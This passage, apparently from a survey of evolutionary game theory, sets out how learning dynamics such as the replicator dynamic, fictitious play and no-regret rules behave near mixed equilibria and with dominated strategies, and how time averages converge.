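Two cases remain. If some players mix but leave other actions unused, the same argument applies to the actions in use. If each player uses a single action but one of them has another best response, that player can shift a little weight to it without creating any payoff difference among the actions in use. The new state is also a rest point, so play that starts there doesn't return to the original state.

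So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, describe a more general version of the idea. Close to a mixed equilibrium, many learning rules behave almost like linear systems whose own effects add up to zero, so they cannot pull play in from every direction at an exponential rate. Slower convergence is still possible. Take matching pennies with 2 added to every payoff and use Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic, which divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of heads and let *v* = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is row's expected payoff before the 2 was added. The product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) is largest at the equilibrium. The ordinary replicator dynamic keeps it constant, but under Maynard Smith's version its logarithm rises at rate

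4*v*²/(4 − *v*²),

so play spirals in to the equilibrium. Both rules are payoff-monotone, and in fact aggregate monotone. The stability of a mixed equilibrium can thus depend on details that payoff monotonicity leaves open.

### Mixed equilibria in a single population

The volume argument fails for a single population, because an action's payoff then depends on its own share. Hopkins uses a version of the hawk–dove game, in which two people do badly if they choose the same action:

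| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0, 0 | *a*, 1 − *a* |
| **Second** | 1 − *a*, *a* | 0, 0 |

Here *a* is between 0 and 1. If a share *x* of one population uses the first action, that action's payoff is *a*(1 − *x*) and the second's is (1 − *a*)*x*. The difference is *a* − *x*, so the first action's share grows when it is below *a* and shrinks when it is above *a*. Play therefore converges to the mixed equilibrium *x* = *a* from any start with both actions in use.

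If each role instead has its own population, with a share *x* of the row population and *y* of the column population using the first action, row's log ratio changes at rate *a* − *y* and column's at rate *a* − *x*. When *x* is slightly above *a* and *y* slightly below it, *x* rises and *y* falls, and each movement reinforces the other. The populations converge to a strict equilibrium in which one role always uses the first action and the other always uses the second. The mixed equilibrium is now unstable, although the payoffs have not changed. An experimenter who assigns fixed roles is therefore in effect testing a different dynamic from one who draws everyone from a single pool.

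Maynard Smith and Price's concept of an evolutionarily stable state generalises the single-population example. A state *x*\* is evolutionarily stable if, at every other state near it, a small group playing the actions in the proportions *x*\* would earn more than the population average. A Nash equilibrium only requires that, when the population is at *x*\* itself, no small group could earn more than the average by playing the actions in other proportions.

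Every evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. To prove it, weight the logarithms of the current shares by the equilibrium shares:

d/d*t* Σ*x*ᵢ\* ln *x*ᵢ = Σ*x*ᵢ\**F*ᵢ − *m*.

The right-hand side is the small group's payoff minus the population's average. This difference is positive near *x*\*, so the sum on the left increases. The sum is largest when current play equals *x*\*, so play moves towards *x*\*. In the hawk–dove game, the right-hand side equals (*a* − *x*)². However, some asymptotically stable states are not evolutionarily stable.

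Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, extended the result beyond the replicator dynamic. His condition is slightly stronger: unused actions must have strictly lower payoffs than those in use, and the small group's advantage must grow linearly as play moves away from the state. States that meet this condition are asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic and under broad families that include the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Ross Cressman had already covered imitative dynamics in all but borderline cases.

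The population's average play can converge to a mixed equilibrium even when individuals' own mixtures do not. Hopkins cites results by Vincent Crawford showing that mixed equilibria are unstable when each person adjusts their own probabilities by reinforcement. Under fictitious play, differences between people can also let the average converge. In the hawk–dove game with *a* = 1/2, two players who start with the same beliefs switch actions at the same time, so they choose the same action every round and always earn 0. In a large population whose initial leanings towards the first action are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone chooses that action in round one. The half with weaker leanings then switch, so the population reaches the mixed equilibrium after one round.

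### A weaker test for mixed equilibria

Asymptotic stability may be too strong a requirement for a mixed equilibrium. So and Ma study a weaker property, uniform stability. Roughly, an equilibrium is uniformly stable if play near it is not driven away under any of a broad range of rules, including smoothed best responses and a family that includes the replicator dynamic. They distinguish a pointwise version, which restricts payoffs only at the equilibrium, from a local version, which restricts them throughout a neighbourhood.

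The main result is that if a mixed equilibrium is locally uniformly stable, no nearby joint change in strategies gives every player a higher payoff than that player's equilibrium strategy would have earned against the same opposing strategies. Holding the opposing strategies fixed in this comparison removes benefits that players receive from others' choices but cannot affect.

Matching pennies passes the test, since row's difference is 4(*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2) and column's is the negative of that. They can never both be positive. In the battle of the sexes, however, both players' differences equal

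18(*p* − 4/9)(*q* − 5/9).

The mixed equilibrium fails because both players gain if they move together towards A or towards B. These gains also drive play away from it under the replicator dynamic, because each player's move towards an action makes the same move more profitable for the other.

So and Ma also prove that play can converge to a locally uniformly stable equilibrium if players respond smoothly to payoffs and take small enough steps. After *T* rounds, the remaining error is of order 1/√*T*. If an equilibrium lacks even pointwise uniform stability, some rules in their family always stay at least a minimum distance from it, however small the steps. Strict equilibria have no comparable link to joint gains. For example, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is asymptotically stable, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

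### Strictly dominated actions

If action *j* strictly dominates action *i*, then *j*'s payoff advantage is always at least some δ > 0, because the opponents have finitely many combinations of actions. Under the replicator dynamic, ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) therefore falls at a rate of at least δ, whatever the opponents do. The ratio *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ shrinks at least as fast as *e* to the power −δ*t*, so *x*ᵢ goes to zero. For other payoff-monotone dynamics, the same argument works with the smallest difference between the two growth rates in place of δ. That difference is also positive because growth rates are continuous.

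This argument doesn't require play to converge or the opponents to learn. But the dominated action may become very common before it disappears. Sandholm gives a single-population game in which action 1 always yields 1 and action 2 always yields 2, so action 2 dominates action 1. Action 3 yields four times the share of the population using action 2. Suppose half the population start with action 1, nearly half with action 3, and one in a million with action 2. Under the replicator dynamic, action 1 first displaces action 3, which yields almost nothing while action 2 is rare. At about time 6.6, 99.7% of the population use action 1. Action 2 later becomes common enough to drive out action 1.

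Once an action has nearly disappeared, others may become dominated in what remains of the game. Suppose heads gives row a payoff 1 higher than tails whatever column does, while column gets 1 for matching row and 0 otherwise. Tails is dominated for row, but neither of column's actions is dominated at first. If 10% of the row population start with heads, tails is initially column's best response, and the share of the column population playing it grows. Under the replicator dynamic, the share of the row population playing heads reaches one half at about time 2.2. After that, heads gives column the higher payoff, and tails disappears from the column population too. The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds of elimination. If only one action per player survives, play converges to that profile.

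Sometimes no single action dominates *i* but a mixture does. Suppose the opponent plays left or right and the payoffs are

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 4 |

An equal mixture of top and bottom always has a payoff of 2, so it strictly dominates middle. Convex monotonicity, which ensures that a mixture grows faster than a single action with a lower payoff, is enough to eliminate middle. If *v* gives the weights in the dominating mixture, then Σ*v*ₖ ln *x*ₖ − ln *x*ᵢ rises without limit. The sum is never above zero, so ln *x*ᵢ must fall without limit, which means *x*ᵢ goes to zero. The replicator dynamic is convex monotone, so it also eliminates actions strictly dominated by a mixture.

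Payoff monotonicity alone is not enough. Suppose growth rates are ln(1 + *F*ᵢ) and the opponent plays left and right for equal periods. Top and bottom then each grow at an average rate of ½ ln 5 (about 0.80), while middle grows at ln 2.5 (about 0.92) and eventually takes over.

The opponent's alternation is imposed from outside in this example, but it can also arise within a game. Hofbauer and Weibull proved that whenever growth depends on payoffs through a non-convex function, some game has a strictly dominated action that survives from a large set of starting points. They added a fourth action to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the other three actions cycle, which keeps payoffs changing.

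### Large steps in discrete time

The ordinary replicator dynamic has the same problem when it runs in rounds. Dekel and Scotchmer, in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), showed that an action that is never a best response can survive if people inherit only single actions. Under the discrete rule from the previous section, each round multiplies an action's weight by *C* + *F*ᵢ, apart from a factor common to all actions. If *C* = 1 and the opponent alternates between left and right, two rounds multiply the weights of top and bottom by 5 × 1 = 5 each. They multiply middle's weight by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so middle grows relative to both.

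The result changes if people can also inherit mixed strategies. A type that always plays top and bottom with equal probability earns 2 in each round, so its weight is multiplied by 9 over the two rounds and it displaces middle. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, strategies that are never best responses then disappear.

Smaller steps, which correspond to a larger *C*, also solve the problem. Top's multiplier over two rounds is proportional to *C*(*C* + 4) and middle's to (*C* + 1.5)², so middle disappears if *C* is above 2.25. Viossat shows that for any given game and dominated action, some *C* is large enough. No single value works for every game. Exponential weighting eliminates middle at any step size because its log ratios change in exact proportion to payoffs. The discrete replicator rule also eliminates any action that a *single* other action strictly dominates, however large the steps.

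### Rules that revive unused actions

Even an action strictly dominated by a single other action can survive under rules that bring unused actions back. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, build an example from rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Under the Smith dynamic, play moves away from the mixed equilibrium and settles into a permanent cycle.

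Next, add a fourth action, "twin", that is identical to scissors. People who consider switching are equally likely to consider scissors or twin, so the two gain users at the same rate. Each loses users in proportion to its current share, so the more popular one loses more, and their shares become equal. Now reduce twin's payoff by a small amount *d*. Scissors then strictly dominates twin, but a slight change in payoffs moves the cycle only slightly, so twin keeps a positive share forever.

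The penalty doesn't have to be tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how large *d* can be if twin is still to reach a given share again and again:

| Share that twin keeps reaching | Smith | Brown–von Neumann–Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | *d* up to 0.31 | *d* up to 0.14 |
| 5% | *d* up to 0.47 | *d* up to 0.19 |
| 1% | *d* up to 0.66 | *d* up to 0.22 |

Twin survives larger penalties under the Smith dynamic because people compare its payoff with their own current payoff. Someone doing badly with rock or paper may find twin an improvement even when its payoff is below the population average.

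A general theorem states that for every dynamic meeting four conditions, some game has a strictly dominated action that survives from most starting points. The dynamic must respond continuously to payoffs and shares, satisfy positive correlation, and come to rest only at Nash equilibria. Away from equilibrium, it must also bring an unused best response into use. The theorem doesn't apply to the best-response dynamic, which isn't continuous. Under that dynamic, nobody who revises chooses a dominated action, so the action's share decays exponentially.

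The theorem also casts doubt on the elimination result for imitation. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of scissors to an identical twin never changes, so if the twin is even slightly worse, its share relative to scissors shrinks forever. A small departure from pure imitation can undo this. In a milder game, where a loss has a payoff of −1.1, Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% replicator dynamic with 10% Smith dynamic, and a slightly inferior twin survived. Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that dominated actions can also survive under pure imitation if the way people encounter others' actions favours rare or common ones.

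In the examples that Hofbauer and Sandholm study, strictly dominated actions survive only because play never settles. If it did settle, its limit would be a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a strictly dominated action. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice that an action is dominated will stop using it, but they argue that in large and complicated games people may not know enough about payoffs to notice.

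### Weakly dominated actions

Weakly dominated actions can survive even when play converges and every action starts in use. Consider this game:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **a2** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

For row, a1 weakly dominates a2, because they pay the same against b1 and a1 pays 2 more against b2. For column, b1 strictly dominates b2. Let *x* be the probability of a1 and *y* the probability of b1. Row's payoff advantage from a1 is 2(1 − *y*), and column's from b1 is *x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − 2*x*. The replicator dynamic is therefore

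*ẋ* = 2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) and *ẏ* = *y*(1 − *y*)(3 − 2*x*).

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and the factor 1 − *y*. Rearranging gives

(3/*x* + 1/(1 − *x*)) d*x* = (2/*y*) d*y*.

Integrating both sides shows that 3 ln *x* − ln(1 − *x*) − 2 ln *y* stays constant, which means that

*x*³/((1 − *x*)*y*²)

is constant along each path. Since b2 is strictly dominated, *y* goes to 1. The final value of *x* therefore solves *x*³/(1 − *x*) = *K*, where *K* is the constant's value at the start.

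| Starting *x* | Starting *y* | *K* | Final *x* | Final probability of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.682 | 31.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0044 | 0.155 | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |

Every limit is a Nash equilibrium. When the column player always plays b1, both of the row player's actions give the row player a payoff of 2, so any mixture of them is a best response. Since *K* is finite whenever play starts with all actions in use, *x* never reaches 1 and a2 always survives.

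a2 survives because it earns less than a1 only while column still plays b2, and b2 dies out exponentially. The payoff advantage that a1 accumulates over all time is therefore finite. It is about 0.76 in the first row of the table and 0.50 in the second, and the log ratio of a1 to a2 rises by exactly those amounts. The advantage is smaller in the second case because b2 does worse, and so disappears faster, when a2 is common.

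A weakly dominated action can also survive under rules that can revive unused actions. Under the Smith dynamic, 2*x* − ln(1 − *x*) − 2*y* stays constant in this game, and play that starts at *x* = *y* = 0.5 ends with a2 at about 28%. The best-response dynamic does eliminate a2, because a1 is the unique best response whenever *y* is below 1, and people switch to it at a constant rate however small its advantage. Whether a weakly dominated action survives therefore depends on how strongly people react to very small payoff differences.

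Balkenborg and colleagues analyse a similar game in which each player has a weakly dominated action. Under the replicator dynamic, every equilibrium in the continuum is stable but none is asymptotically stable, not even the one without dominated actions. A small disturbance moves play to a neighbouring equilibrium, and the dynamic does not bring it back. In the game above, each disturbance that briefly revived b2 would push row a little further towards a1.

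Refinements of Nash equilibrium are rules for discarding implausible equilibria, and most of them reject any equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated action. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, note that Nachbar, as well as Dekel and Scotchmer, were among the few to challenge this, because simple adjustment rules can lead to such equilibria. An equilibrium that learning can reach may still be implausible in data.

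In the entry game from the first section, the outcome can depend on whether fighting, a weakly dominated action, survives. Suppose 1% of potential entrants enter at the start and 3% of incumbents would acquiesce. Under the replicator dynamic, entry dies out before incumbents have learned much, and play ends with no entry and about 96% of incumbents still prepared to fight. If 10% enter at the start instead, incumbents meet enough entrants to learn to acquiesce, and play converges to the strict equilibrium in which all potential entrants enter and all incumbents acquiesce.

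## When the average of play converges although play does not

Under the replicator dynamic, play in matching pennies circles the equilibrium forever, but each player's time average tends to one half. Let *p* be the share of heads in the row population, which wants to match, and *q* the share in the column population. Then

*ṗ* = *p*(1 − *p*)(4*q* − 2) and *q̇* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2 − 4*p*).

The logarithm of *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) therefore changes at rate

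(1 − 2*p*)(4*q* − 2) + (1 − 2*q*)(2 − 4*p*) = 0.

Because the product never changes, play stays on one closed loop around the equilibrium. No point on the loop is a rest point, so play keeps circling. Starting from *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, for example, both shares swing between 0.1 and 0.9, and one circuit takes about 8 units of time.

To find the averages, integrate row's log ratio of heads to tails. Its change between time 0 and time *T* is

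∫(4*q* − 2) d*t* = 4*T*(*Q* − 1/2),

where *Q* is the time average of *q*. After a full circuit the log ratio is back where it started, so *Q* is exactly one half. At other times the log ratio differs from its starting value by at most 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, so *Q* is within 1.1/*T* of one half. After 100 units of time the average is off by at most 0.011, while *q* itself still swings between 0.1 and 0.9. Column's log ratio gives the same result for the average of *p*.

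### The general result for two players

The same calculation works in any two-player game in which replicator play stays away from the boundary, meaning that every action's share stays above some fixed positive level. Integrating the log-ratio identity and dividing by *T* gives

(1/*T*) × [change in ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ)] = average of *F*ᵢ − average of *F*ⱼ.

The change in the log ratio is bounded, so the left-hand side goes to zero. Over a long period, all of a player's actions therefore have the same average payoff.

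An action's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so its average payoff over time equals its payoff against the time average of those probabilities. In the limit, all of a player's actions do equally well against that average, so any mixture of them is a best response. The two players' time averages therefore approach the set of Nash equilibria. If only one equilibrium uses every action, they converge to it.

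A conserved quantity keeps play away from the boundary in two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium (*x*\*, *y*\*) with all actions in use. Consider

Σ*x*ᵢ\* ln *x*ᵢ + Σ*y*ⱼ\* ln *y*ⱼ.

The first sum changes at a rate equal to what *x*\* would earn against current play minus row's current payoff, *u*. Since *x*\* earns the value of the game, *v*, against any strategy, this rate is *v* − *u*. The second sum changes at rate *u* − *v*, so the total stays constant. No share can approach zero, because the total would then fall without limit. In matching pennies, the total is half the logarithm of the product above.

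If the time averages of play in a two-player game converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium, even if play approaches the boundary. Suppose that action *i* has a lower payoff than action *j* against the opponent's limiting average. Then ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) eventually falls at a steady average rate, so *x*ᵢ and its time average both go to zero. The limit therefore gives positive probability only to best responses. In some games, however, the time averages do not converge.

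### Three or more players

With three players, an action's payoff can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose two partners each have a button, and a lamp lights only if both press. A third player guesses whether the lamp is on. The guesser gets 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and each partner gets the negative of the guesser's payoff.

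Let both partners start with the same probability *x* of pressing. Their situations are identical, so their probabilities stay equal. The guesser's log ratio of "on" to "off" changes at rate 4*x*² − 2. Play follows a closed loop, as in matching pennies, so the average of *x*² is one half. But the square of the average of *x* is less than one half by the variance of *x*.

On the loop where *x* swings between about 0.47 and 0.90, its average is about 0.69. If the two partners pressed independently with probability 0.69, the lamp would be on only 47.6% of the time, and the guesser's only best response would be "off". But the guesser's time average is one half on each guess, so the time averages are not a Nash equilibrium. Along the loop, the lamp is on half the time because the partners' probabilities rise and fall together.

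Piliouras and Schulman (2017) studied a large class of such games between two teams in *Learning Dynamics and the Co-Evolution of Competing Sexual Species*, where each player is a gene and each team is a species. They proved that each team's combined output, averaged over a closed orbit, equals its equilibrium value in the underlying two-by-two game. The joint frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

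The averaging argument still holds if players interact only in pairs. In a pairwise game, also called a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of several others and adds up the payoffs. An action's expected payoff then contains no products of opponents' probabilities, so its average payoff over time is again its payoff against the opponents' average strategies. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) uses this in zero-sum networks, where all players' payoffs sum to zero. When such a network has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, the conserved quantity above extends to the network, with one sum per player, and the time averages converge to equilibrium. The paper also covers games whose payoffs change in response to play, by treating the changing environment as an extra player.

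Current play may be much less regular than a loop. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of pairwise games with six players and two actions each in which replicator play can be chaotic. They started from a known chaotic model of three populations, in which members of a population also play against each other. They then gave each population a twin, which it plays against instead of itself. If twins start with identical probabilities, their probabilities stay identical, and the six-player game reproduces the chaotic motion. That motion stays away from the boundary, so every player's time average converges to the mixed Nash equilibrium. The joint frequencies converge to a correlated equilibrium that differs from the Nash equilibrium.

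The result depends on the twins starting identically. When Piliouras and colleagues simulated ten runs in which the twins' starts differed by about one part in 100,000, the difference grew exponentially. Play moved to the boundary, where four players each settled on a single action and the other two kept cycling. Where play ended up depended on the initial difference.

### Payoff monotonicity is not enough

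Other payoff-monotone dynamics need not have Nash averages, even in matching pennies. Let row adjust at 1 + *q* times the replicator speed, while column follows the ordinary replicator dynamic:

*ṗ* = (1 + *q*)*p*(1 − *p*)(4*q* − 2) and *q̇* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2 − 4*p*).

Row's better-paid action still has the higher growth rate, so the dynamic is payoff-monotone. In fact it is aggregate monotone, the strictest of the conditions discussed earlier. Play still follows closed loops, because

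*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)²*e*²*q*

stays constant, where the last factor is *e* to the power of 2*q*.

Over a full circuit, row's log ratio returns to its starting value, so the average of (1 + *q*)(4*q* − 2) is zero. Write *d* for *q* − 1/2. The condition then says that the average of (3/2 + *d*)*d* is zero, or

average of *q* = 1/2 − (2/3) × average of *d*².

Row's log ratio rises while *q* is above one half and falls while *q* is below it. Row adjusts faster when *q* is high, so a rise takes less time than a fall of the same size. Play therefore spends more time where column mostly shows tails.

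On the loop through *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, *q* ranges from about 0.12 to 0.83, with a time average of about 0.454 and a mean squared deviation from one half of 0.069. Row's only best response to that average is tails, which would earn 0.092. But row's time average is exactly one half, because column still follows the ordinary replicator dynamic, so the pair of averages is not an equilibrium. On very large loops, *q* spends almost all its time near 0 or 1, and its average approaches one third.

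Weighting each moment by row's speed, 1 + *q*, restores the result. The average of (1 + *q*)*q* divided by the average of 1 + *q* is exactly one half. An observer who only counts actions cannot calculate this weighted average without knowing how row's speed varies.

Some speed factors leave the average unchanged. If row's speed depended only on row's own mixture, say 1 + *p*, then dividing both sides of row's equation by the factor would leave a function of *p* alone on the left. Its integral would return to its starting value after each circuit, so the average of *q* would again be one half. Piliouras and Schulman's proof for teams uses the same step. But a factor of 1 + *q* applied to both players would shift the average, even though play would still follow the ordinary replicator loops, because it would move faster through the parts of the loop where *q* is high.

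### Averaged replicator play follows the best-response dynamic

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, explained why replicator averages behave so much like the best-response dynamic. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of two actions' shares depends only on their starting shares and their accumulated payoffs. In a two-player game, an action's accumulated payoff is *t* times its payoff against the opponent's time average. With equal starting shares, therefore,

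*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ = *e* to the power of *t* × (payoff of *i* − payoff of *j* against the opponent's average).

Suppose *i* earns 0.1 less than *j* against the opponent's average. At time 10, *i*'s share would be 37% of *j*'s, and at time 100 about 0.005%. So current play is close to a best response to the opponent's *past average*, and gets closer over time.

In matching pennies the players nevertheless keep mixing. Their average play approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/*t*, so the payoff difference between heads and tails against the opponent's average shrinks at the same rate. The exponent is *t* times this difference, so it neither grows nor vanishes, and current play keeps circling.

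The time average *X* moves towards current play *x* at rate

*Ẋ* = (*x* − *X*)/*t*.

Since *x* is nearly a best response to the opponent's average, the averages nearly follow continuous-time fictitious play. The factor 1/*t* only slows the motion, and rescaling time to ln *t* removes it. The averages then follow the best-response dynamic with errors that shrink to zero.

Hofbauer and colleagues used this link to transfer results from one dynamic to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, the best-response dynamic always approaches the set of Nash equilibria, so the averages of replicator play do too. This holds even when no equilibrium uses every action, a case that the conserved quantity does not cover. The link requires payoffs that are linear in opponents' play, so it extends to pairwise games but not to all games with three or more players.

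### Fictitious play in zero-sum games

Around 1950, George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the opponent's past frequencies of play, as a method of solving games. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works for two-player zero-sum games. As Moon states Robinson's theorem, the time averages of play approach the set of equilibria whatever the players' starting beliefs and however they break ties.

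The duality gap measures distance from equilibrium and can be used to compare speeds of convergence. Let *M* be the most that row could earn against column's time average, and let *L* be the least that row's time average could earn against any strategy of column's. The gap, *M* − *L*, is the total that the two players could gain if each best responded to the other's average, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

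Under the continuous-time best-response dynamic, the gap *M* − *L* shrinks exponentially. Let *u* be row's payoff when both players use their current best responses. Column's mixture moves towards column's best response, against which row's current best response earns *u*, so *M* changes at rate *u* − *M*. By the same reasoning, *L* changes at rate *u* − *L*, so the gap changes at rate −(*M* − *L*). Continuous-time fictitious play follows the same path more slowly, and its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits this rate to a 1998 paper by Christopher Harris.

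Players overshoot in individual rounds because a player changes action only after the opponent's record has shifted far enough. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, describes the sequence of play in ordinary rock-paper-scissors (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie) when both players break ties in favour of rock, then paper. Each player chooses rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last.

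| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Length of next run | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 61 | 0.044 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 601 | 0.0044 |

A hundred times as many rounds reduce the gap to a tenth, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*. Late in this sequence, a stretch of 600 rounds might contain nothing but rock. The two players' actions also match in every round, so they always tie.

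Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game. The guarantee available at the time, which Harold Shapiro derived from Robinson's proof, was much weaker. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, it gives a rate of *t* to the power of −1/(*m* + *n* − 2), so the exponent is −1/18 when both have ten.

The conjecture is false. In 2014, Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found slower convergence, but their example required players to break ties in a specially chosen, changing way. Wang then found a ten-action game with no ties after the first round in which the gap shrinks only as *t* to the power of −1/3. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next, and the links cancel some of the players' progress. Each copy in effect starts afresh whenever play returns to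 it.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). After a prescribed first action, every best response is unique, so the result does not depend on how ties are broken. Cutting the gap to a tenth eventually takes about 10,000 times as many rounds with 20 actions, and about 100 million times as many with 76. They checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant.

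Their construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and adds actions in stages. Some of the new actions become best responses only after a long stretch of play in the smaller game. Playing them restores the relative payoff totals at a higher overall level, so another long stretch can begin. The accumulated payoff of the best fixed action therefore grows faster than the square root of time. In these games, the duality gap is twice that payoff divided by *t*.

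Robinson's theorem still holds in all these games, but no single power of *t* bounds the gap in every zero-sum game. Karlin's rate holds in some classes. Abernethy and Wibisono, with Kevin Lai, proved it in 2021 for games in which row earns a positive amount when both players choose the same action and nothing otherwise, if players break ties in a fixed order. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved it for a weighted generalisation of rock-paper-scissors when both players start alike. Nobody has characterised the games in which it holds, or determined how slow convergence can be for a given number of actions when players break ties in a fixed way. In the games of Abernethy and colleagues, the exponent shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of actions, while the classical guarantee allows it to shrink as one over that number.

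### Low regret in zero-sum games

Another argument for convergence of averages uses regret and doesn't depend on the path of play. A player's regret is the total payoff the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual choices, minus the total payoff the player earned. A learning rule is called no-regret if, whatever the opponents do, average regret per round goes to zero or below.

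For the replicator dynamic, the regret bound takes one line. The growth rate of action *i* is its payoff minus the player's average payoff *m*, so integrating gives

∫(*F*ᵢ − *m*) d*t* = ln *x*ᵢ(*T*) − ln *x*ᵢ(0) ≤ −ln *x*ᵢ(0).

A player who starts with equal weight on *n* actions therefore never has regret above ln *n*, however long play lasts. Sorin (2020), in *Replicator Dynamics*, surveys the discrete counterpart, where exponential weighting over *T* rounds with a step size of 1/√*T* keeps total regret below a constant times √*T*.

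In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their time-averaged strategies are nearly an equilibrium. Let *u* be row's average payoff over the whole period, and let *r* and *s* be the average regrets of row and column. Row's best fixed action earns *u* + *r* against column's time-averaged strategy. Column's best fixed action limits row's time-averaged strategy to *u* − *s*. The duality gap is the difference between these two payoffs, *r* + *s*. Two exponential-weight players can therefore bring the gap below a constant times 1/√*T* in every zero-sum game, including those where fictitious play is much slower. For replicator players who start from equal shares in matching pennies, the gap is at most 2 ln 2/*T*, or about 1.4/*T*.

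The speed-factor example shows that total regret under a payoff-monotone rule can grow in proportion to time. Row earns zero on average over the loop described above, but would have averaged 0.092 by always showing tails. Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret against arbitrary opponents either. In matching pennies, an opponent who predicts a fictitious player's next choice can win every round, while the better of "always heads" and "always tails" would at least break even.

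### Coarse correlated equilibrium in other games

Outside zero-sum games, the argument fails because the players' average payoffs need not add up to zero. Each player may earn more than they would if everyone independently played their time-average strategies, and so have no regret even though those averages are far from best responses to each other. No-regret rules still guarantee, in any finite game, that the joint frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

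A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one action while the others' choices kept following the distribution. In a correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by switching even after learning which action was drawn for them. In Sorin's example, the players of ordinary rock-paper-scissors always tie, on each action a third of the time. Neither would gain by committing to any one action in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who was told "rock" would know that the opponent had rock too, and would switch to paper. Fictitious play with the tie-breaking order above approaches this distribution. In every two-player zero-sum game, each player's own frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form an equilibrium strategy, even though the joint frequencies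 may be very different from those of independent play.

In other games, even the separate frequencies can be far from equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which two drivers choose between two roads. A road costs each driver 1 if they use it alone and 2 if they share it. On either road, a driver can also pay a pointless fee of, say, 0.2. Paying is strictly dominated. Suppose the drivers alternate roads so that they never meet, and both always pay the fee. Each driver's cost is then 1.2 per round. A driver who committed to one road without the fee would share it half the time, at an average cost of 1.5. Neither driver has regret, yet both use strictly dominated actions in every round. Their time averages cannot be a Nash equilibrium, since each driver would do better by dropping the fee.

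Piliouras and colleagues also show that no-regret rules can produce this behaviour. Each driver follows a private schedule while the observed costs match those expected under it, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm if they ever differ. Neither driver needs to know the other's costs. The rules are contrived, but they meet the definition of no regret, so that property alone does not rule out dominated actions.

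When each player has only two actions, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Committing in advance to the second action changes a player's choice only when the first is drawn, so it has the same effect as switching to the second whenever the first is drawn. This is why Piliouras and Schulman's team games and the chaotic six-player game lead to correlated equilibria.

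The replicator dynamic cannot reproduce the drivers' record of beating every fixed action by at least 0.3 per round. It eliminates strictly dominated actions, but it also prevents a player from doing much better than the best fixed action in hindsight. At any moment, at least one of a player's *n* actions has a share of 1/*n* or more, and by the formula above, playing that action throughout would have earned at least the player's actual total minus ln *n*. The player's advantage over the best fixed action is therefore at most ln *n* in total, and its average per unit of time cannot stay above zero in the long run.

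## Classes of games in which current play converges

Time averages can approach an equilibrium while current play keeps circling. For current play to converge, the payoffs need more structure. Most proofs of convergence use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that depends only on current play and either only rises or only falls until play stops. In potential games, one such function works for every payoff-monotone dynamic. In stable games, different learning rules need different functions, and some payoff-monotone dynamics don't converge.

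### Potential games

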